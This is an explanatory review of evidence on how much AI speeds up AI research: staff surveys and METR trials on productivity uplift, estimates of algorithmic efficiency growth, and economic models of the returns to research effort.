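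Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* offered answer options such as getting up to 20% more done in the same time, which is closest to the third reading. METR (2026) reviewed another survey, which Anthropic had used in a February 2026 risk report, and judged it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR's own survey has problems too. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. The researchers could look at public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

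### From faster staff to faster progress

Even if the 4x figure for individuals is accurate, a company's AI progress would not be four times as fast, partly because AI speeds up some tasks more than others. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, responded that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, it limits total output however fast the coding goes. An engineer who used to spend half the week coding, and needs the other half to decide what to build and to check the results, can at most double their useful output.

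The larger reason is compute. Anthropic points out that its researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, and estimates that a 4x uplift speeds up its overall progress by less than 2x. It thinks a 2x speed-up would require an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40x. If progress rises as a fixed power of staff productivity, these figures imply an elasticity of about 0.19, and a 4x uplift speeds up progress by only 1.3x. Forethought's 900-fold increase would give a 3.6x speed-up on the same formula, well within the range of its interviewees' answers.

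Redwood Research considers 40x far too high. It assumes that the pace of algorithmic research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, which sets the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute to 1 (economists' attempts to estimate it have been inconclusive). Staff who work four times as fast with the same experiment compute then improve algorithms 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But only about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

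The result depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, which means a 4x uplift would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. The low end matches what Anthropic's figures imply. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about the exponent, and the 4x figure does not help settle it. With Redwood Research's own estimates of 1.55x for uplift and 0.55 for the exponent, progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

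This also helps reconcile the polls. The AI Futures Project asked about the whole company and METR asked about individuals, so their results should differ even if AI had not improved in between. AI did improve, and METR's respondents put the value of their own work at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026.

METR suggests asking managers and people who study productivity for a living, who may be less biased than staff reporting on themselves. Redwood Research would rather ask a few employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than a representative sample of those who don't.

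### Self-reports against a stopwatch

METR ran the only study it knows of that compares people's estimates of AI's effect on their work with experimental results for the same people on the same measure. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks they needed to do on open-source projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026).

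These programmers were judging work they had just done, in a field they knew very well, and they still mistook a slowdown for a speed-up. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If everyone overestimated by the same factor, Anthropic's 4x would become 2.7x, and METR's range of 1.4x to 2x would become 0.9x to 1.3x. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor from other people and better tools, but it gives an idea of how far off a sincere answer can be. METR's own employees, who know this result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the 2026 survey.

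The trial is much weaker evidence about how AI affects productivity now, because it tested tools from early 2025 on large, mature projects whose programmers needed little help navigating the code. It also measured how long tasks took, which is not direct evidence of how fast a company improves its models.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

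By then, however, the experiment no longer worked properly. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one never finished any task randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. The missing people and tasks are likely to be those for which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. It calls the data only very weak evidence of how much larger, and is redesigning the study.

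Refusing to work without AI is a sign that people value it. But the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time, so enthusiasm can't replace measuring how much time it saves.

### One company's progress since October 2025

Another way to test reports of uplift is to check whether a company's models have been improving faster. Anthropic tracks this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. In the April system card, Anthropic found that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the record into two periods. It did not attribute this speed-up to AI. In interviews, the people responsible for the gains Anthropic could identify said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. When staff claimed that Mythos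 Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, the contribution usually turned out to be smaller on closer inspection.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a later outside investigation that reached a different conclusion about the most recent period. A METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits what Anthropic had reported in April.

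The estimate of the acceleration is imprecise, ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4x if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

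If METR's estimate is about right, AI alone was making Anthropic's progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. By Redwood Research's formula, that would require AI to make staff about four times as fast, the same figure as in the April poll, although the models were better by October. Starting from the 1.4x estimate instead, the formula requires staff to be about twice as fast. With the elasticity implied by Anthropic's April figures, 1.8x would require an uplift of more than 20x, which nobody has reported. So unless METR's estimate is much too high, Anthropic probably underestimated how strongly its progress responds to research labor. The comparison isn't exact, because METR measured the change from an earlier period in which AI already helped a little, and because AI agents that work on their own add research that no employee would count as personal uplift.

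Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Forethought's interviewees, by contrast, expected experiment compute to become the main limit. But they were imagining 900 times as much labor, while Anthropic's staff were at most a few times as productive as before, and the company was still adding chips.

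## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

To calculate the return to research effort, economists need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, has risen, and any error in that growth rate carries over into their result. Surveys of what people think research effort is worth can't measure it. Published estimates range from less than 1.5x to 60x a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an algorithm and in the size of the models they studied.

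The simplest method is to reproduce an old result with as little compute as possible. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. Matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so A rose about 1.7x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead estimated progress statistically from results that others had published.

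### What scaling leaves unexplained

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. A scaling law is an equation that gives the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. Ho and Besiroglu's team took a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022 and added two productivity terms. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with A and β, their equation is

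L = E + a/(q_N·N)^x + b/(q_D·D)^y

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants a, b, x and y describe how fast the loss falls as models and datasets grow.

The productivity terms q_N and q_D represent progress. If q_D doubles, a model learns as much from a given amount of text as it used to learn from twice as much. The team assumed that both terms grow exponentially over time, at rates g_N and g_D. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so effective compute is proportional to q_N·N·q_D·D, and the growth rate of A is g_N + g_D.

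They then collected the size, training data, date and loss on standard test texts of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted the equation's constants and growth rates to this data. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In the version they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means A grows 2.7x a year (range 1.8x to 6.3x). Most later work rounds the 2.7x to 3x.

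Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold rise in A. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold in the same years, so on a log scale slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute came from larger training runs. Nobody has observed the 22,000-fold gain directly, because that would have required someone in 2014 to train an enormous model with the methods of the time.

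This method estimates algorithmic progress without examining any algorithm. Like the residual in growth accounting, q_N and q_D include every improvement over time that doesn't come from more parameters or tokens. Ho and colleagues (2024) point out two limitations that later proved very important: they can't distinguish better text from better use of text, and their equation gives an innovation the same value at every scale.

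### Labs choose their own compute

The fit also assumes that all labs publishing on the same date have equally good algorithms, though some obviously have better ones. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains why this can distort the result. Labs learn from small experiments how good their algorithms are, then decide how much compute and data to use. So the quality of a lab's algorithms, which the dataset doesn't record, may be correlated with the size of its training runs.

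Suppose labs with strong algorithms can release a leading model without a huge dataset, while weaker labs compensate with more data. Published models with large datasets then tend to have worse algorithms, so data looks less useful than it is and the fitted exponent y is too small. This inflates the estimate of progress in two ways. Growth in data explains less of the fall in loss, so more of the fall is attributed to time. The analyst then divides the fall attributed to time by y to get a rate of progress, and a smaller y gives a higher rate. If the biggest labs instead have both the most data and the best algorithms, the method understates progress.

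Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, setting true data-efficiency growth at 45% a year. The method estimated 93% a year when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated labs differ.

Some evidence suggests that selection inflates the estimated growth rate. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the data give y of about 0.37, while the fit to published models gave about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, the growth rate would be overstated about ninefold, and 3x a year would fall to 1.13x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two figures could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. Its first author, Anson Ho, nevertheless described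 the note as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

Experiments avoid the problem, since the experimenter decides which algorithm gets how much compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000x by experiment. They started with a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components were:

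- the activation function, a simple formula that each artificial neuron applies
- the method of keeping track of word order
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range
- the schedule for adjusting the learning rate during training
- the optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters

Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together saved only 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7x. Both figures include the saving from replacing the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Even after adding generous estimates from the literature for better data, tokenizers and other changes, the total stayed under 100x.

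The team found the missing gains when it varied model size, training LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The improvements made to transformers since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew, from 7.9x at a modest level of performance to 29x at a better one. Extrapolated to 2017 compute budgets, the advantage was about 77x.

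They calculated a second gain of this kind without training any models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the model, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling. The choice of rule makes little difference in small runs, but at 2023 compute budgets the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. It is unclear how many labs followed the older rule.

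Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year, at about 10^22 FLOP (arithmetic operations), the compute that a notable model typically used in 2023. On a log scale, 88% of this gain comes from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which both save more in larger runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20x, or 1.3x a year, which they note is slower than the improvement in computer chips.

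They describe the gap between 3,360x and 22,000x as a factor of 6.5, which better data, tokenizers and innovations they didn't test might explain. The true gap is wider, because the 22,000x figure covers only the nine years from 2014, while their 3,360x covers eleven. The same pace over eleven years would give about 200,000x, or about 60 times what they could explain.

Their total is uncertain. The largest training runs in the study used around 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. If the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers were 25% smaller, the total would be 485x, or 1.8x a year. If it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860x, or 2.6x a year. An earlier version of the paper estimated 21,400x at the frontier and 155x at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, and the rates of 2.5x and 1.5x a year that Cunningham and colleagues quote match those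 older totals. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers.

Scale could also be more important if the saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, grows with compute. The team assumed a constant 2x saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving grew with compute. One found a saving of 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20x at 10^20 FLOP.

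### One gain in capability, several rates

The curves Gundlach's team fitted can show how much the assumption about scale matters. In these curves, the unavoidable loss is 1.9. An LSTM trained with C FLOP has a loss 39.7·C^(−0.067) above that floor, and an early-style transformer's is 74.9·C^(−0.089) above it.

Suppose the best model in some year is an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP, and the best model ten years later is a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP. The loss has fallen from 5.26 to 2.73. An LSTM would have needed about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 2.73, or 1,290 times as much as the transformer used. An analyst who believes that algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale concludes that A rose 1,290-fold in ten years, or 2.05x a year, for everyone.

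A university group that could afford only 10^16 FLOP throughout would disagree. By switching to the transformer, it gained a factor of 14.

| Training compute | Saving from the switch | Yearly rise in A over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 14x | 1.30x |
| 10^18 FLOP | 62x | 1.51x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 283x | 1.76x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1,290x | 2.05x |

Now suppose that someone invented the transformer halfway through the decade and nobody invented anything else. The university group's A jumps by a factor of 14 in year five, then stays constant. At the frontier, where compute quadruples every year, A jumps by a factor of 133. It then keeps rising by 1.57x a year, or about tenfold by the end of the decade, only because frontier developers buy more chips.

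The measured rate of progress depends as much on the baseline as on the budget. Progress in the second half of the decade is zero when measured against the transformer instead of the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues find the same for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. The choice of slope also affects the result. An analyst who applied the transformer's slope to both models in the example would attribute nearly all of the improvement to compute and find that A had risen only 7-fold, or 1.2x a year.

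So a growth rate of A measured at the frontier partly reflects growth in training compute, and crediting all of it to researchers overstates their contribution. But researchers do deserve some of the credit for the gains that came with more compute, because the extra compute in the example would have achieved much less without the transformer.

### From loss to benchmarks

All of these figures are for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, many of the largest gains have come from later stages, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. A model's loss on old test texts doesn't measure those gains.

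Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used benchmark scores. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models approach full marks, so the team combined 38 of them into one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, chosen so that together they best reproduce 1,324 published scores. The team then assumed that

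capability = k·ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of one generation share the same data and methods, so this avoids much of the selection problem that Whitfill described. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives the yearly growth of A in logs, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so A rose about 6x a year.

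The result depends heavily on the number in the denominator, as in Whitfill's argument. The estimate is 4x a year with Llama 2's value of k and 20x with Llama 3.1's, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The team also had too little data to test whether k has changed, so their 6x estimate is based on the assumption that progress is the same at every scale.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also gives an estimate for the whole of training. Cunningham and colleagues report it as 3.5x a year, while Epoch AI lists it as 3x with a 95% interval from 2x to 40x. The paper is mainly about METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Because time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model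 implies that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The model assumes that a software-only acceleration can't happen, so it can't be evidence against one.

Ho's personal best guess in early 2026 was about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess could change from day to day. One comparison supports a lower figure of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although the two took the same amount of training compute. Ho also finds 10x hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate A should have risen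 about a millionfold between them.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach each level of capability. A weighted average over the levels gives 60x a year, though Epoch AI lists the median as 16x. This measures how quickly others can catch up with a level that someone has already reached. Labs can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the reduction looks like a better algorithm, even though distillation does little to advance the most capable models.

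Several estimates cluster around 3x or 4x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) lists three: the halving time of eight months from the 2024 paper, a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of 3x derived from falling prices. These estimates agree less than they appear to, because a fall in the compute needed to reach a given loss is not the same as a fall in what customers pay.

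### Where data ends and algorithms begin

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2, from 2023, yet performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. Labs used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they also generate synthetic exercises, build copies of websites for models to practice in, and pay experts to write problems and worked answers. Millidge admits that the argument rests more on experience than on detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on both old and new data with the same compute.

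Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment. They chose one openly published training recipe and one openly published dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains equal 1.51x per year from data and 1.24x per year from recipes.

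The two savings multiply to 44x, but changing both at once saved only about 15x, or 1.57x a year. As in Gundlach's experiments, combining separately measured improvements overstates the total. Patel and Han found little interaction between data and recipes, but they measured it in test scores, and effects that add up in scores need not multiply when converted into compute.

Their result supports Millidge for small models, but there are reasons to expect a smaller difference in large ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. Careful filtering also shrinks the dataset, which forces a large model to read the same text many times. And many recipe improvements are meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in a small run. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written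 material, which are central to Millidge's case.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses records from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible on the same eight chips, with the dataset held fixed. The records imply that A rose about 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. Adding gains from data raises the total to around 300-fold, or 2.2x a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over the same years, or about 2.5x a year.

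Gundlach doubts that better text explains most of the extra factor of ten. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten times or more. Using a larger dataset once would have greatly reduced the compute needed for training, even if the text had been no better. Gundlach estimates that better text, with the quantity held fixed, reduced that compute by only a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. Most people would count knowing how much text to use and how often to repeat it as algorithmic knowledge.

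The equation from 2024 can't settle this, since better text and better use of text both raise q_D. The answer also depends on the test, because material written to resemble exam questions helps on exams but may not lower a model's loss on ordinary web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still does better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. Some of the rise in A measured on benchmarks is therefore a change in what models are good at. The boundary matters for the return to research because expert-written data takes money and labor to produce. If its benefits are counted in A, that money and labor must be counted in research effort too.

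Which growth rate to use depends on the purpose. The estimates at fixed, small scale come closest to describing progress at a lab that can't add chips, but they come from models trained with millions of times less compute than today's largest, and none includes post-training. The whole-stack estimates include at least some post-training, but they also include the effects of growing compute.

| Source | Yearly rise in A | Period | What counts as an algorithm |
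|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 3x (1.8x to 6.3x) | 2012–2023 | Everything in pre-training except the number of parameters and tokens |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 2.1x | 2012–2023 | Architecture, training methods and the balance of model size and data; no data quality |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10^16 FLOP | About 1.3x | 2012–2023 | The same |
| Gundlach | 1.6x, or 2.2x with data | 2019–2026 | Everything that speeds up training of a small model to a fixed loss |
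| Patel and Han | 1.24x for recipes, 1.51x for data, 1.57x for both | 2019–2025 | Published recipes and datasets, at 10^19 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x (1x to 50x) | Models up to GPT-5 (2025) | Everything that raises benchmark scores at a given training compute, without distilled models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3x to 3.5x | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training, with some post-training |
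| Epoch AI | About 10x (2x to 50x) | Early 2026 | All of training, including data and post-training |
| MIRI | 60x (median 16x) | Recent models, to 2025 | Everything that lets a cheaper model match an earlier one |

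## Measuring research effort and estimating its returns

To calculate the return to research, r, an economist needs the growth rate of research effort as well as that of algorithmic efficiency. The choice of what to count as effort can change the result as much as the disputes about algorithms do. If algorithms improve 3x a year, counting the staff and chips of the leading AI labs gives an r of about 1, while assuming that effort across the whole field grows by 20% a year gives about 6.

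### Dividing one growth rate by another

The idea production function sets the growth rate of A, written g_A, equal to θ·R^λ·A^(−β). Taking logarithms of both sides, and then their rate of change over time, gives

growth rate of g_A = λ·g_R − β·g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. On a balanced growth path the left side is zero, because g_A is constant, and so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

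Both growth rates have to be logarithmic, because r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If efficiency triples in a year, g_A is ln 3, or 1.10. If effort grows by 20%, g_R is ln 1.2, or 0.18, and r is about 6. Dividing the percentage growth rates, 200% by 20%, would wrongly give 10.

Cunningham and colleagues consider balanced growth a reasonable assumption for the past, since algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate research. The assumption also fails for a while after a hiring boom. Suppose r is 1, β is 0.5, and effort has long grown by 20% a year, then starts to triple every year. Algorithmic progress takes time to respond, so the ratio of the growth rates is only 0.37 after two years and 0.76 after five. An estimate based on the recent expansion of AI labs could therefore be too low,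 by an amount that depends on β.

### What counts as effort

Researchers have measured effort by counting papers, authors, employees, tests of new code, and money spent. A count that misses half of all researchers still gives the correct r as long as the missing half grows at the same rate as the rest. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimate can be wrong when the two halves grow at different rates.

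In an example from Erdil and colleagues, an economist measuring research effort on chess programs could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base, so it produces a lower r. Sometimes no suitable count is available. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity, but they couldn't put together a matching record of effort because so many kinds of research, from electric generators to LEDs, had contributed to the decline.

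AI research also needs chips, and a count of people leaves them out. To combine the two, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. Suppose a lab spends two thirds of its research budget on compute and one third on staff. Adding 1% more compute then costs twice as much as adding 1% more staff. If both additions raised research effort equally, the lab would get twice as much for its money by hiring, so it should move money from chips to people. It should stop only when the last dollar buys the same effort either way, which happens when the elasticity of effort to compute is twice its elasticity to staff. If doubling both inputs doubles R, the two elasticities add up to 1, so they must be two thirds and one third, the same as the spending shares. The growth rate of effort is then

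g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E

where S_L and S_E are the shares of spending on labor and experiment compute, and g_L and g_E are their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. They add that nothing depends on the assumption that doubling both inputs doubles R, since λ takes care of any diminishing returns to R as a whole.

The argument assumes that the lab chooses well and can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If it chooses badly, its spending still shows what it believes each input is worth. If it can't get all the chips it wants, it spends too little on compute, and compute's share of spending understates how much compute matters.

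An economist could instead take the growth of total research spending and subtract the growth of prices. But Cunningham and colleagues know of no suitable price index, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. Running AI systems that do research is a third input, and there are no public figures for what labs spend on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues still leave this input out because they think its share of spending is probably small. If it keeps growing at that rate, g_R will soon be much higher than estimates based only on staff and chips.

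### Chess programs and other software

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of estimating r. Besides the simple division above, economists have used linear regression. Taking logarithms turns the idea production function into a straight-line relationship between the growth rate of A, the level of effort and the level of A, so a regression can find the λ and β that fit best. This method needs a long record of both effort and progress.

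The team's own two methods model progress as partly random, with an upward drift, small fluctuations and occasional jumps. The first, maximum likelihood estimation, picks the parameters that make the observed history most probable, and works best with plenty of data. The second, Bayesian inference, starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in, so it works even with very little data.

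Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has unusually detailed records of its progress. Its developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024, and each update comes with an estimate of how much it improved the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount. They measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. Progress was mostly gradual, with one large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks.

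Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% range is roughly 0.54 to 1.12, so a value above 1 is possible but not likely. The tests measure how many experiments the project ran, which is closer to experiment compute than to the number of programmers, so the result is only indirect evidence of what more programmers would achieve.

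For four other kinds of software, the team had only one number for progress, the average growth rate of efficiency over several years. It measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on the subject, and estimated r with the Bayesian method.

| Field | What efficiency measures | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Compute needed to train a model to a given accuracy | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
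| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Amount of experience needed to reach a given score | 1.6 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) | Speed of solving | 1.1 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | Speed of solving | 3.5 |

The range for computer vision runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. All four central estimates are above 1, but none is statistically significantly different from 1. Epoch AI describes the method as a Bayesian update on a single data point, which leaves no way to check how well the equation fits. It gives more weight to chess, where the data are better. For comparison, r is about 0.3 for the US economy in Bloom and colleagues' data, and 0.25 in the team's replication.

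Even with long records, researchers may not be able to tell which measure of effort to use. Erdil and colleagues think any serious measure should at least explain the history of A better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). They found that often none of the available measures does. Researchers must then use judgment to choose between papers, people and money, because the data can't show that one is better.

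### The case for returns above 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these figures in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to argue that r for AI software is probably above 1. They define r as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. When effort grows exponentially, that total grows at the same rate as current effort, so this definition gives the same ratio as before. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many papers as the last one, r is exactly 1, the dividing line. If it takes three times as many, r is 0.63, and if it takes one and a half times as many, r is 1.7.

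Eth and Davidson start with the estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision, and cite preliminary work by Epoch AI that found r to be at least as high for language models. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. A study of many classes of algorithms found that the median class became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of US programming jobs grew about 12-fold, while computer science degrees grew about 25-fold at the bachelor's level and 20-fold at the master's level. These increases amount to around 7% a year, so r is about 4.

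They advise being especially skeptical of this figure, and the spread behind the median is a good reason to be. Nearly half of the classes hardly improved at all, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. With the same 7% growth in effort, r is close to 0 for the first group and above 10 for the second, and AI could resemble either.

Eth and Davidson argue that the estimates for AI miss two kinds of progress, each of which might double r. One is better post-training and better tools for finished models, whose gains multiply those from better training algorithms. The other is new capabilities, which matter more in practice than doing old tasks with less compute. Their best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4. This is still lower than Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI.

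All of this evidence comes from a period when researchers had more chips every year. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2. The low end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the high end applies if methods that need little compute, such as better prompting, can produce large gains.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Tom Houlden made these adjustments explicit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with the figure for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps to estimate the return to AI research labor alone, for a company whose compute no longer grows.

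| Reason for the change | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI smarter | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves models further | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | Reduced by a quarter | 3 |
| There are no new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

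The first change matters most. When training efficiency doubles, a company can train a model with twice the effective compute, which gives it a smarter model rather than more copies of the old one. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate how many copies of the old model would be as useful for research. Small machine learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2, which lies between these estimates.

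The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months while researchers moved to increasingly large computers. Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed at AlexNet's level and found a doubling every 16 months. The last step assumes that software can still improve by a factor of about 10^10, and that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement until it reaches zero. Three tenfold improvements by 2030 would then reduce r by about 0.5.

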